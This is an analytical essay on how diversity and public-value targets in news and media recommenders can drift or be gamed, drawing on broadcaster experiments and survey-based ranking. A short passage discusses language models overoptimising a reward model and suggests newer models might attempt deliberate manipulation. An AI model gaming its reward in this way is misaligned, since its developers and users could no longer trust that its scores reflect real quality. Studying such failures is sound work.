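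In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared recommendations with clicks for 1,583 users of a mobile news app over the first six months of 2026. On a scale from 0 (all articles in one category) to 1 (articles spread evenly across categories), recommendations scored 0.84 and clicks 0.54. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks.

Much of this apparent disregard for variety arises because people click on far fewer articles than an app recommends, and a handful of articles can't cover many categories. When Park compared each user's clicks with an equal number of randomly chosen recommendations, the gap in category spread shrank to 0.03 for users with at least five clicks and to 0.01 for those with at least ten. Another measure still showed a difference. For the 251 users with the fullest records, two randomly chosen clicked articles were about eight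 percentage points more likely to share a category than two randomly chosen recommended articles.

The more serious problem for a diversity target is that most of the articles people opened were not on the recommendation list. On days when the app had logged a list for the user, only 11.3% of the articles people opened were on it. About two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. A publisher could therefore have fully met a target for the list without changing most of what people read. The logs show what the app recommended, but not what appeared on the user's screen, and they record categories and publishers, but not viewpoints. They are good evidence that a publisher should measure diversity across the whole app, but not that readers avoid opposing views.

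At a minimum, a publisher can measure how evenly views are spread across the sections of a news site and, separately, how evenly clicks are spread, as *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) does.

### Producers who write to the classifier

In the quota example, flagged articles make up 18% of the supply. If they get three of every ten places and unflagged articles get the other seven, being flagged roughly doubles an article's expected exposure. Writers on an open platform would therefore have good reason to learn what triggers the flag, such as a paragraph quoting the other side. If they raised the share of ordinary articles with false flags from 10% to 20%, the average feed would contain only 0.43 genuine articles, but the metric would still be three.

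Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of response to the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A reward for opposing views could similarly lead a partisan site to publish weak arguments for the other side. Readers who mistook these for the other side's best arguments would be worse off than if they had seen none.

In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a mathematical model in which recommendations change users' tastes while creators change their work to attract users. They proved that such a system always polarises and loses diversity. Common methods of promoting diversity didn't prevent this, but *top-k truncation*, which recommends only the few most relevant items, could. One plausible reason is that creators whose work reaches only a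 well-matched audience have less reason to imitate what everyone else likes. The result is theoretical, and polarisation in the model doesn't mean hostility between political parties. But it suggests that making each recommendation list more diverse could make what people produce less diverse, so a platform needs to measure both.

A classifier can also reward the wrong feature without anyone trying to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained to score well with a *reward model*, a program that predicts the quality of an answer. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. A viewpoint classifier could similarly learn to count quoted politicians. The 2022 experiments did not cover deliberate manipulation because their models weren't capable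 enough for it, so they are not evidence that newer models won't attempt it. People who write for a recommender have always been capable of it.

News organisations are less exposed to this kind of gaming than social platforms. Vrijenhoek points out that they control their own content and its quality, and usually show readers a limited number of items instead of an endless feed. An editor can tell a journalist to stop padding articles with token quotations.

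### What if the target leaves something out?

A target can cause harm even if the measurements are perfect and nobody games them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved this for objectives that omit something people value. Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about four things, namely advertising revenue ($s_A$), quality of engagement ($s_B$), content diversity ($s_C$) and community well-being ($s_D$). The total value is their sum, but attention and screen space are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another:

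$$U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D, \qquad s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100$$

Suppose a chronological feed starts with low revenue and engagement quality but high diversity and well-being, and that none of these four measures can fall below zero. The table shows how they would change under different objectives.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
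| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Maximise revenue and quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Maximise quality and diversity | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Maximise all except well-being | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |

A system that maximises revenue and quality at first raises overall utility, then lowers it below its starting level. Adding diversity to the objective doesn't prevent this, because the system then sacrifices whatever the objective still omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of their four attributes as the objective, and each pair eventually led to a loss of utility.

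The general theorem concerns a world with $L$ valued attributes and an objective that includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. It makes four assumptions:

- The value $U$ and the use of resources $C$ are continuous, and both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$.
- The system's objective is continuous and always rises with each attribute it includes.
- The objective never changes, and the system keeps pushing it towards its maximum.
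- For every level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is *compact*. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.

Under these assumptions, for any level of value $u$, however low, optimisation will eventually bring the total value down to $u$ or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this decline is guaranteed for every such objective only if the compactness condition is met.

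Adding more metrics is therefore only a partial answer. In the table, adding diversity to revenue and quality raises the final value from 14.1 to 17.3, which is better than the starting point and a good reason to add diversity. But the result depends on well-being having a floor of zero. If well-being could fall much further, gains elsewhere might not make up for the loss. The theorem still applies as long as even one valued attribute is missing. In practice, each new metric also brings its own errors and opportunities for gaming. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) argues that such distortion is partly unavoidable because of the nature of metrics.

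Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system could hold every omitted attribute constant, which is hard to do for things nobody has listed. Or the designer could keep revising the objective to include whatever currently gives the most value for the resources it uses, a ratio they call *sensitivity*:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the recommender example this equals $1/(2s_i)$, so at the starting point it is 0.25 for revenue and quality and 0.08 for diversity and well-being. The designer would be right to pursue revenue and quality at first, but would need to revise the objective once those two overtook diversity and well-being. This approach guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer revises the objective. The designer must also see how every attribute is doing,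 including those that no metric covers, and this is probably the hardest condition for a real platform to meet.

### Why a diversity target might drift less

Diversity targets have an advantage over engagement because they are usually bounded. A newspaper that wants 30% of its feed to present opposing views gains nothing by reaching 60%, whereas a platform can always benefit from more watch time. The theorem assumes that more is always better, so it doesn't apply to a bounded target on its own. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a news recommender designed for diversity, sets out target values to compare its scores against. A target of equal shares across five stances would also not reward a list drawn only from the two extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss reducing the risk from badly specified objectives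 by limiting how hard a system optimises.

However, the quota in the opening example was bounded too, and it still lost half of its genuine articles to drift. This happened because the flagged articles for the reserved places were chosen by engagement, which has no upper limit. A bound stops a system from pursuing diversity to an absurd extreme, but it doesn't protect the quality of what counts towards the target. If the newspaper was willing to lose some clicks, it could raise the average number of genuine articles from 0.75 back to 1.5 by filling those places at random, or do better by letting editors choose.

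Diversity targets are also easier to re-audit than targets for users' long-term satisfaction, because anyone can read an article to judge its viewpoint. Each month, staff can label a fresh sample of what the feed showed and retrain the classifier on its mistakes, which is roughly the regular revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* argues that tests before launch can miss effects that appear only once an algorithm is in use, so the audits have to continue after launch. Audits are weaker where the staff labeling the sample disagree about an article's viewpoint, and they can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for.

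A diversity target doesn't reward compulsive use. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open something but stays on impulse. Suppose a tempting video holds this user for 30 minutes and a more rewarding one for 10. An algorithm that maximises time will favour the tempting video unless the user turns it down more than two-thirds of the time. A target for the *share* of viewpoints in a feed gives the algorithm no reason to prefer the longer video, since another hour of scrolling doesn't raise the share. It therefore avoids the reliance on fast, emotional reactions that Lerman blames for the failure of engagement targets.

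Only targets for what people are shown have this advantage. These targets can be met even if readers scroll past every opposing view, so a publisher might set a target for what readers open instead. But a recommender could meet that target by finding the opposing articles most likely to infuriate them, which would bring back some of the problems of engagement.

The signs of drift should therefore differ between organisations. A public broadcaster that makes its own programmes has few outsiders trying to fool its software. Most likely, either the metric stays on target while staff find fewer genuine examples in the feed, or the broadcaster meets its target in a list that few people use. On an open platform, the gap between the metric and what staff find should also widen over months as producers learn what the classifier scores highly.

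## What have public broadcasters built, and what did their tests find?

Long before they had recommenders, public broadcasters promoted programmes that few viewers would have picked for themselves. Schedulers used "hammocking", placing a programme of high public value between two popular ones and relying on people not to change channel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022) describes this practice, drawing on 2021 interviews with staff at the BBC and six other European broadcasters.

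On-demand viewers go straight to what they want, so broadcasters now need a recommender to do the job of the schedule. Many use *public value metrics*, such as catalogue coverage or diversity, which stand for part of a broadcaster's remit. A broadcaster can rank programmes by such a metric, set it as a limit that recommendations must meet, or only monitor it. This choice affects the risk of proxy drift, because a metric that nobody optimises is unlikely to drift.

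### ARD's test of five kinds of recommendation

ARD, the network of Germany's regional public broadcasters, runs a video service that reaches about 2.7 million people a day. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, report a two-week test on this service in spring 2025. During the test, 109,318 registered users received about 1.43 million recommendations.

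The team assigned users at random to five groups. Three groups, each with 30% of the users, got personalised recommendations:

- The *nearest-neighbour* model finds programmes that tend to have the same viewers as those a person has already watched.
- The *matrix factorisation* model describes every viewer and programme by 600 learned numbers and looks for good matches.
- The *auto-encoder* is a neural network that learns to fill in the gaps in incomplete viewing histories, then recommends what it would expect to find in a person's own history.

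Of the other two groups, each with 5% of users, one got random programmes and the other got random selections from an editors' list of highlights. In the table, playback rate is the average share of a programme that people played. For popularity share, ARD counted the top 2% of programmes as popular.

| Group | Click rate | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
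| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Auto-encoder | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

The nearest-neighbour model, the simplest of the three, had a significantly higher playback rate than every other group, though its lead over the other personalised models had a small effect size. The differences in click rate between the three models could be due to chance. The nearest-neighbour model also had the best coverage and the lowest popularity share of the three, and took 14 minutes to train, compared with nearly four hours for the auto-encoder. The auto-encoder had scored best on all four accuracy measures when tested on old viewing records, so ARD would have made a different choice based on those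 records.

Hauck and colleagues conclude that engagement and public value need not conflict. That is true of the choice between these three models, but it doesn't show that ARD could raise coverage further without losing viewers. Random selection had perfect coverage and the lowest click rate, so there must be a trade-off between it and the nearest-neighbour model. To find it, ARD would have to add a coverage term to one model and gradually increase the term's weight.

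By contrast, the nearest-neighbour model had the lowest diversity score. The paper defines this metric as the average *similarity* between the descriptions of recommended items, yet treats a higher score as better. The figures are probably distances, because the random group had the highest score, and randomly chosen programmes should differ from each other more than programmes chosen to suit one person. If they are similarities, the nearest-neighbour lists were the most varied. Either way, the personalised models' scores differed by only 0.03.

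The coverage figures also overstate how widely the recommendations were spread, because a programme counts as covered after one recommendation, and a group with 30% of the users would have received about 430,000 recommendations. The nearest-neighbour model could therefore cover 78.6% of the available programmes while giving 79.4% of its recommendations to the most popular 2%. Some of that concentration came from the programmes it could choose from, since even random picks had a popularity share of 44.5%.

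The editors' list was a weak baseline because it covered 3.6% of the catalogue and stayed the same for the whole two weeks, while the models retrained every other day. The result is weak evidence about how the models would compare with editors who update a front page every few hours.

The test also can't show whether public value metrics resist drift. ARD trained all three models on viewing behaviour and only monitored the public value metrics (coverage, diversity and popularity share). Even if it had trained on them, two weeks would have been too short for drift to appear. Nobody measured whether viewers were better informed or felt better served.

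### ZDF's four metrics and its bandits

At ZDF, Germany's other national public broadcaster, automatic recommendations produced half of the viewing that began on the start page of its video service, according to *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023), a set of slides from ZDF's recommender team. The team aimed to automate and personalise the service almost completely while still meeting ZDF's remit.

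That remit requires education, information, advice and entertainment, along with impartial reporting, diversity of opinion and a balanced range of programmes. *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), the abstract of a ZDF talk, acknowledges that there is no easy way to measure such values directly. ZDF therefore translated them into four metrics:

- *Coverage* is how much of the catalogue the system recommends.
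- *Novelty* is how often it recommends niche programmes.
- *Diversity* is how varied the recommended programmes are.
- *Serendipity* is how often it recommends something outside a viewer's known interests.

None of the four metrics measures impartiality or diversity of opinion, so they are mis-specified as measures of the whole remit. For a viewer who watches only crime dramas, recommending an obscure crime drama would raise novelty, and recommending a popular cookery show would raise serendipity and diversity, but neither programme would tell the viewer anything about politics. ZDF would presumably reply that editors and supervisory boards are responsible for impartiality when programmes are made, and that the recommender only needs to help people find them. This is reasonable for a single documentary, but a recommender could still recommend only the documentaries that suit one side.

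ZDF also tried bandits, algorithms that mostly recommend what looks best but sometimes explore by trying other items. One filled a row of newly available programmes that staff had previously chosen by hand, and the team compared its clicks, coverage and topic diversity with those of the editors' selection. The stated aim was to improve the public value metrics through exploration. This is a weaker commitment than ranking by those metrics, because exploration spreads recommendations across more programmes whatever the bandit is set to maximise.

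A second bandit filled some of the large promotional slots at the top of the start page, choosing items by type of user. It showed about 150 different items a day and drew what Grün calls a high number of clicks for those positions. These are early results, though, and the number of items doesn't show what kinds of programme they were. Grün also reports that "mechanical diversity" (randomness and rules that force different programmes into a list) had helped ZDF's business measures since 2019. That fits the evidence that many recommenders can gain some diversity without doing worse on other measures.

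ZDF has since developed a broader measurement system, the ZDF-Compass. In *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?*, Riemann studies it as an attempt to measure public service values without relying only on audience appeal.

### How BBC editors grade a recommender

From around 2019, BBC engineers built a recommender that suggests four further articles partway through a news story. They first judged prototypes by six measures, including whether a list contained an article the user went on to read, how much the items differed and how recent they were, but later relied less on these measures. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, some prototypes scored better but editors "just didn't like" the results. Editors asked for more depth or more breadth, and the engineers had to work out what that meant.

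The team therefore made the editors' judgement the main test. Editors graded each list as unacceptable, inappropriate, satisfactory or appropriate, and explained why. The pass mark, agreed in advance, allowed no unacceptable lists and at most 10% inappropriate ones. Engineers revised the system until editors approved it in May 2020, and staff then checked the live version every week. Further rules excluded articles that might, for example, be in contempt of court or unsuitable for children.

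Editorial value is therefore a limit here, which offers some protection against drift because editors judge the recommendations themselves and exceeding the pass mark brings a system no benefit. The weekly checks also continue after launch, when drift would appear. But editors can grade only a small sample. If they grade 200 lists and find none unacceptable, the true share of unacceptable lists could still be as high as 1.5%, which would be many on one of the world's most visited news sites. The BBC team tried to reduce this risk by choosing difficult articles for the test. Personalisation would make sampling even harder, since each article could have a different list for every reader.

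After the news recommender went live, the BBC measured how often people clicked on its suggestions. The developers acknowledged that clicks were only a rough proxy for satisfaction.

BBC Sounds, the BBC's audio service, also tested its new recommender on staff before the public. Thirty employees under 35 compared its suggestions with an outside supplier's, without knowing which were which, and over 60% preferred the BBC's. In later tests on the live service, the team optimised for clicks, plays and completed plays. Interactions with the "Recommended for You" row rose by 59% overall and by 103% among people under 35.

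These gains are large, but they are for one row, and a better row can take clicks from the rest of an app. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* describes a 2010 Google News test in which a new method raised clicks on recommended stories by 30% without raising clicks across the whole site. The BBC Sounds figures also don't measure public value. The service applied editorial rules, such as recommending only one episode from each series, but it still ranked recommendations by engagement.

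Staff approval doesn't reliably predict how audiences will respond either. Channel 4, a British public service broadcaster, asked employees to compare recommendations for its video service and choose those that best reflected its values, such as taking risks. It later tested its new system on viewers and found no significant effect.

### Ranking by public value at NPO and Swedish Radio

The Dutch broadcaster NPO goes further than ARD, ZDF or the BBC by ranking programmes on a public value score. In 2021 a panel of 1,500 experts and ordinary citizens rated its programmes from 1 to 100, taking into account the diversity of people and viewpoints in them. NPO combined this score with predicted engagement in one section of its on-demand service. By 2025 the score came from the daily app poll that Meese and Herbertson describe.

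In NPO's experiments, far fewer people watched the system's recommendations when staff gave the public-value score too much weight. "People are not willing to watch it anymore", said Arno van Rijswijk, NPO's head of data and personalisation. NPO settled on a low ratio of public value to engagement, so the system still optimises the score, but the score has limited influence. Any further cut in its weight would be displacement.

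NPO also wanted the average public value score of each user's viewing to rise over time. But this average can rise without the user watching anything more valuable. For example, someone who watches one programme scoring 80 and three scoring 40 has an average of 50. If they stop watching two of the lower-scoring programmes, their average rises to 60. A recommender could therefore meet the target just by getting people to watch less light entertainment. Counting the hours people spend on high-scoring programmes would avoid this problem.

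At Swedish Radio, each news story is a separate audio clip. The duty editor rates it on general news value (such as how many people it affects), how well it meets the broadcaster's own public service criteria (for example, by including unusual voices), and how long it will stay relevant. Olle Zachrison, then head of digital news strategy, described these ratings in Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*. The system turns them into a score that determines the clip's ranking in the app and on the website, according to LSE's *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020).

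Zachrison says the approach attracts listeners. The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) reports that, in an analysis of 32,600 clips, those rated high for both news value and public service value had 30–40% more listening. This figure can't show that public service value itself draws an audience, because the system gives highly rated clips better positions, which get more listeners, and big news attracts more listeners than small news. Swedish Radio could test the effect by placing some clips at random and comparing listening at the same position.

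One of the public service criteria is that a report "conveys strong emotions". This may suit a radio station that wants vivid reporting, but engagement ranking already favours something similar, and under a deliberative theory of democracy strong emotion would count against a story. This criterion could also explain part of the extra listening.

Journalists have a reason to care about the ratings because the ratings affect how many people hear a story. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of Swedish Radio from 2018 to 2023, describes how the system turned the station's duty to be distinctive into something staff could act on. If reporters go out into communities more often because this earns a higher rating, the metric is working as intended. It would be drifting if editors began giving that rating to stories that hardly qualify.

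Managers add to this pressure if they also use the ratings to judge staff. *Managing Public Service*, based on observations and interviews at Swedish Radio, found that the project also produced data about newsroom activities. Editors who expect managers to compare departments by their ratings have a reason to rate generously. Swedish Radio could check for inflated ratings by having editors from another department re-rate a sample of old clips without seeing the original scores.

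Software might replace some of this manual rating. According to YEP News, several European public newsrooms use a language model to look for stories that matter across borders, that suggest constructive answers, that include rarely heard voices or that offer in-depth analysis. The tool, called the Public Service Algorithm, leaves the choice of stories to editors. A wrong label therefore does less harm than in an automatic ranking, as long as editors read the stories and don't simply accept the labels.

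### Rules about genre, and the labels they depend on

Belgium's VRT measures what people watch as well as what it shows them. It gives each user an "affinity" score for every category, such as comedy or documentaries, which rises as they watch more of that category. VRT then calculates the *entropy* of these scores, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. Someone whose affinity is spread equally over four categories would score 2 bits, while someone with 85% in one category and 5% in each of the other three would score about 0.85. VRT uses the measure to check whether new versions of its recommender broaden people's viewing. Its staff like it because they can explain it to colleagues and follow it over time. But the score would not change if someone switched from one party's documentaries to another's.

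Other broadcasters have built variety into their recommendations. *Public Service Media, Diversity and Algorithmic Recommendation* (Sørensen, 2019) draws on interviews with nine European broadcasters between 2016 and 2019. Norway's NRK and the German regional broadcaster BR had software modules for diversity. Another system had a rule that after two programmes of the same genre, such as drama, it should offer the viewer two other genres, such as documentary and news. The person who described this limit called it simplistic.

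Most of Sørensen's interviewees were reluctant to regulate diversity by algorithm because they thought the broadcaster had already ensured it by making a varied catalogue. But a varied catalogue doesn't ensure that people see varied programmes, especially when a recommender gives most of its places to a few popular ones. Their organisations also usually lacked an official definition of diversity, which had long let editors avoid open conflict over it.

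Poor episode descriptions make automatic measures of diversity less reliable. According to Sørensen, some editorial assistants copied a general description from one episode to the next. A system that compares descriptions, as ARD's does, would treat such episodes as nearly identical even if one covered farming and the other the courts. Better descriptions could then raise a broadcaster's diversity score without any change in its recommendations.

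Broadcasters also often put recommendations at the bottom of a page or after a video, where viewers saw little of them. Even an excellent diversity module has little effect in those positions.

### A newspaper that weights news value

Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper, combines editorial and automatic ranking on its front page. Editors place the first four articles and three or four others by hand, and decide which articles the algorithm can choose from. The algorithm then fills up to 90% of the page. It originally used three scores from 0 to 100, weighted 50% for popularity, 25% for recency and 25% for recent click rate. The recency score includes an importance rating from the journalists who publish the article.

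In a 34-day test from November 2023, Aftenposten added a personal relevance score with a weight of 20% for half of about 58,000 subscribers. To make room for it, the newspaper cut the other weights by a fifth. A 20-point lead on recency and news value now added 4 points to an article's final score instead of 5. Journalists' ratings lost some influence although nobody changed what they meant, which is a mild and deliberate case of displacement.

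| | Without personalisation | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles seen per user | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per user | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Clicks per article seen | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Concentration of views by section | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Concentration of clicks by section | 0.552 | 0.542 |

The figures leave out articles that editors placed by hand and articles that nobody clicked. The *Gini index* measures concentration. It is 0 if every section gets the same number of views or clicks and close to 1 if one section gets nearly all of them.

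The click rate rose by nearly 15%, mostly because people saw 12% fewer articles. The number of clicks rose by only about 1%. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* interprets this as readers finding what they want with less effort, which is plausible. But a newspaper that wants readers to notice stories outside their usual interests may not want them to see fewer articles.

Views became more evenly spread across sections, and so did clicks, though less so. The test only monitored diversity, so the improvement was a by-product of personalisation. An even spread can mislead because the index gives football and politics equal weight. Among the most-viewed sections, debate rose from eighth to sixth place, but politics dropped out of the top ten and football entered it. Political stories may also have appeared in the national and world news sections, which stayed at the top.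 An editor who wants informed citizens would therefore need to look at the sections themselves.

Aftenposten kept the personalised ranking after the test. The test ran for a month, longer than ARD's two weeks, but still too short to show whether journalists would start rating their articles higher to make up for the lost weight.

### Which of these metrics could drift?

The organisations differ in how much their public value metrics affect what people see.

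| Organisation | Measure of public value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | Coverage, diversity, popularity share | Monitored |
| ZDF | Coverage, novelty, diversity, serendipity | Monitored, and a stated aim of one bandit |
| BBC News | Editors' grades | Limit |
| NPO | Ratings by the public | Optimised, with a low weight |
| Swedish Radio | Ratings by duty editors | Optimised |
| VRT | Spread of viewing across categories | Monitored between versions |
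| Aftenposten | Journalists' news value | Optimised, within the recency score |
| Aftenposten | Spread across sections | Monitored |

NPO, Swedish Radio and Aftenposten are the best places to look for drift, because they rank by people's judgements of value and have done so long enough for staff to adapt. Their reported results mostly concern viewing, listening and clicks. A direct test would compare old and new ratings of the same material by people with no stake in the ranking.

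Using a metric only for monitoring doesn't entirely prevent proxy drift either. If ARD or VRT repeatedly keeps whichever version has the best coverage or entropy, it is optimising that metric through its launch decisions, even though no model was trained on it. ARD chose once between three models, which is very little optimisation, but choosing between fifty versions over several years would be much more.

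### Do broadcasters still judge success by reach?

Critics argue that public value metrics change little if managers still want the largest possible audience. The media scholar Karin van Es found in 2017 that the European Broadcasting Union and NPO were evaluating trial recommenders by stream starts and average audience per minute, as commercial services do. In 2021, BBC Sounds had a headline target of reaching 900,000 people under 35 by the following March. Sørensen's interviewees said that managers paid far more attention to broadcast audience figures than to measures from the recommender. If managers choose which recommenders to launch based on reach, even a well-designed diversity term could lose its influence at that stage.

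Broadcasters reply that reaching everyone is part of their remit. The public pays for them, and even a fine documentary can't inform people who don't watch it. Reach also differs from engagement because it counts each person once. If a recommender gets one regular viewer to watch ten more hours of drama, total viewing time rises by ten hours but reach stays the same. A target for young listeners can also counteract the tendency of ordinary engagement ranking to serve the existing majority best. Broadcasters recommend only programmes that have passed editorial checks, so chasing an audience is less likely to spread falsehoods than it is on an open platform.

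This is a good reason to distinguish a broadcaster with a reach target from Facebook. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because someone who watches a football match adds as much to reach as someone who watches an election debate. A broadcaster could address this by setting reach targets for particular kinds of programme, such as the share of people under 35 who watch any news in a month.

NPO's dilemma shows why such a target has to combine audience size with value carefully. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, 2 watch a programme with a score of 80 when the ranking gives public value a heavy weight, 10 watch one with a score of 50 when the weight is light, and 20 watch one with a score of 30 when there is no weight. If the broadcaster maximised viewers multiplied by score, the totals would be 160, 500 and 600, and it would drop public value from the ranking. If it counted only viewers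 of programmes that score at least 50, the totals would be 2, 10 and 0, and it would choose the light weight.

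## Do survey-based targets track what users value?

NPO broadcasts few enough programmes that it can poll its audience about them. Social platforms carry too many posts for that, so they use *item-level surveys*, which ask a small random sample of users about single items, such as whether a video was worth their time. The platforms then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any item, and give the prediction a weight in the value function. Cunningham and colleagues reported on a workshop where five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys.

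A survey can pick up things that engagement misses, since someone who watched a video to the end can still say it was a waste of time. Random sampling also helps, because users can't choose to receive a survey. By contrast, a small minority of users accounts for most likes and comments, and organised groups can like and comment on a post to push it.

### From a question to a ranking

YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video and uses a neural network to predict everyone else's answers. Because people rarely give low marks, one version of its survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to separate good videos from excellent ones. Facebook has asked whether posts are worth users' time, inspirational or good for the world. In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of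 political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This is encouraging because the question doesn't mention accuracy, but the test was short.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok adds survey predictions to its ranking:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i) + \sum_j v_j\,s_j(u,i)$$

The first sum is the usual engagement score. In the second, $s_j(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ would give answer $j$ about item $i$, and $v_j$ is the weight on that answer. These weights are presumably negative, because the model predicts complaints, such as saying "I don't like it" or calling a video sexually suggestive. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

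The people who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. Suppose TikTok surveys equal numbers of keen and indifferent users about a video. Among the keen users, 80% like the video and 4% answer. Among the indifferent users, 40% like it and 1% answer. The answers will be 72% positive, although only 60% of those surveyed liked the video. TikTok corrects for this with a second model, which predicts how likely each person is to answer. It then divides each answer by that probability, so a keen user's answer counts 25 times and an indifferent user's 100 times, which brings the estimate to 60%. The correction fails if people with the same predicted probability answer mainly when a video has annoyed them.

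Answers are also scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows its survey question on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views. If one model learns from both answers and behaviour, the behavioural data easily overwhelm the answers. The answers can therefore lose their influence inside the model, before anyone has chosen a weight for the ranking. To prevent this, Kuaishou reserves a separate part of the model for survey answers.

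Kuaishou asks its survey question only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so people have seen what they are judging. But the survey gets no answers about videos that people skip right away.

### How engagement gets back in

One platform reported at the workshop that its predicted and real survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2, which is weak. If both follow bell curves, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer are on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean prediction, but their real answers would be only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking by the prediction would therefore still improve the feed, but only by about a fifth as much as if the predictions were perfect.

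The more serious problem is that the model may use predicted engagement to predict survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks users how well a video matches their interests. The model that predicts their answers takes the main ranking model's engagement predictions as inputs. This is a sensible way to learn from few answers, since people tend to watch and like what interests them, but it can also turn a survey target back into an engagement target.

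Suppose a model has learned that the chance of a good survey answer rises by 3 percentage points for each extra 10% of a video someone is likely to watch. A video maker adds "wait for the ending" to a dull clip, and the share watched rises from 50% to 80%. The predicted chance of a good answer rises by 9 points, even if viewers feel cheated. New answers could eventually correct the model, but at Kuaishou's rate a video with 100,000 views would collect about ten.

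If the ranking already rewards watching, adding the predicted survey answer rewards it a second time. Suppose the share watched has a weight of 1 and the predicted answer has a weight of 2. If the predicted answer rises by 0.3 for each unit of share watched, the effective weight on the share watched is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. A manager who raises the survey weight to give users' opinions more influence will also raise the effective weight on watching.

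Checking a survey against behaviour doesn't establish that it tracks what users value. As evidence of validity, Li and colleagues report that people who say they are satisfied with a video also engage with it more than usual. Some agreement is reassuring, but if answers and behaviour always agreed, the survey would be unnecessary. A better check is to compare posts with the same predicted engagement and see whether those predicted to get better survey answers actually do.

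Meta did at least collect real answers. In tests with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%, which is much better evidence than a rise in predictions. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%. Meta may have found videos that people both liked and watched, but these results can't show what the model would do with a video that people watch and dislike. Only 63.2% of the videos the model identifies as matching a user's interests do so according to the user, up from 48.3% for the rule it replaced.

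### What Twitter users said they wanted

The audit by Milli and colleagues avoids the prediction problem because it used people's own answers. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and rated the emotions in each one, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning, whether it attacked their opponents, and how it affected their view of each side.

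The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Milli and colleagues preregistered these comparisons, and the results for the tweets' content were similar when a language model labeled the tweets.

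By users' own standards, engagement ranking did slightly better than chronological order overall but clearly worse on politics. Epstein and colleagues, who compared X's feed with people's general values, judged engagement ranking more harshly. The poor result on politics suggests that a survey target would help most with political posts, where Facebook tested one.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues simulated a survey-based target. They scored each tweet by the user's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting list had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement feed.

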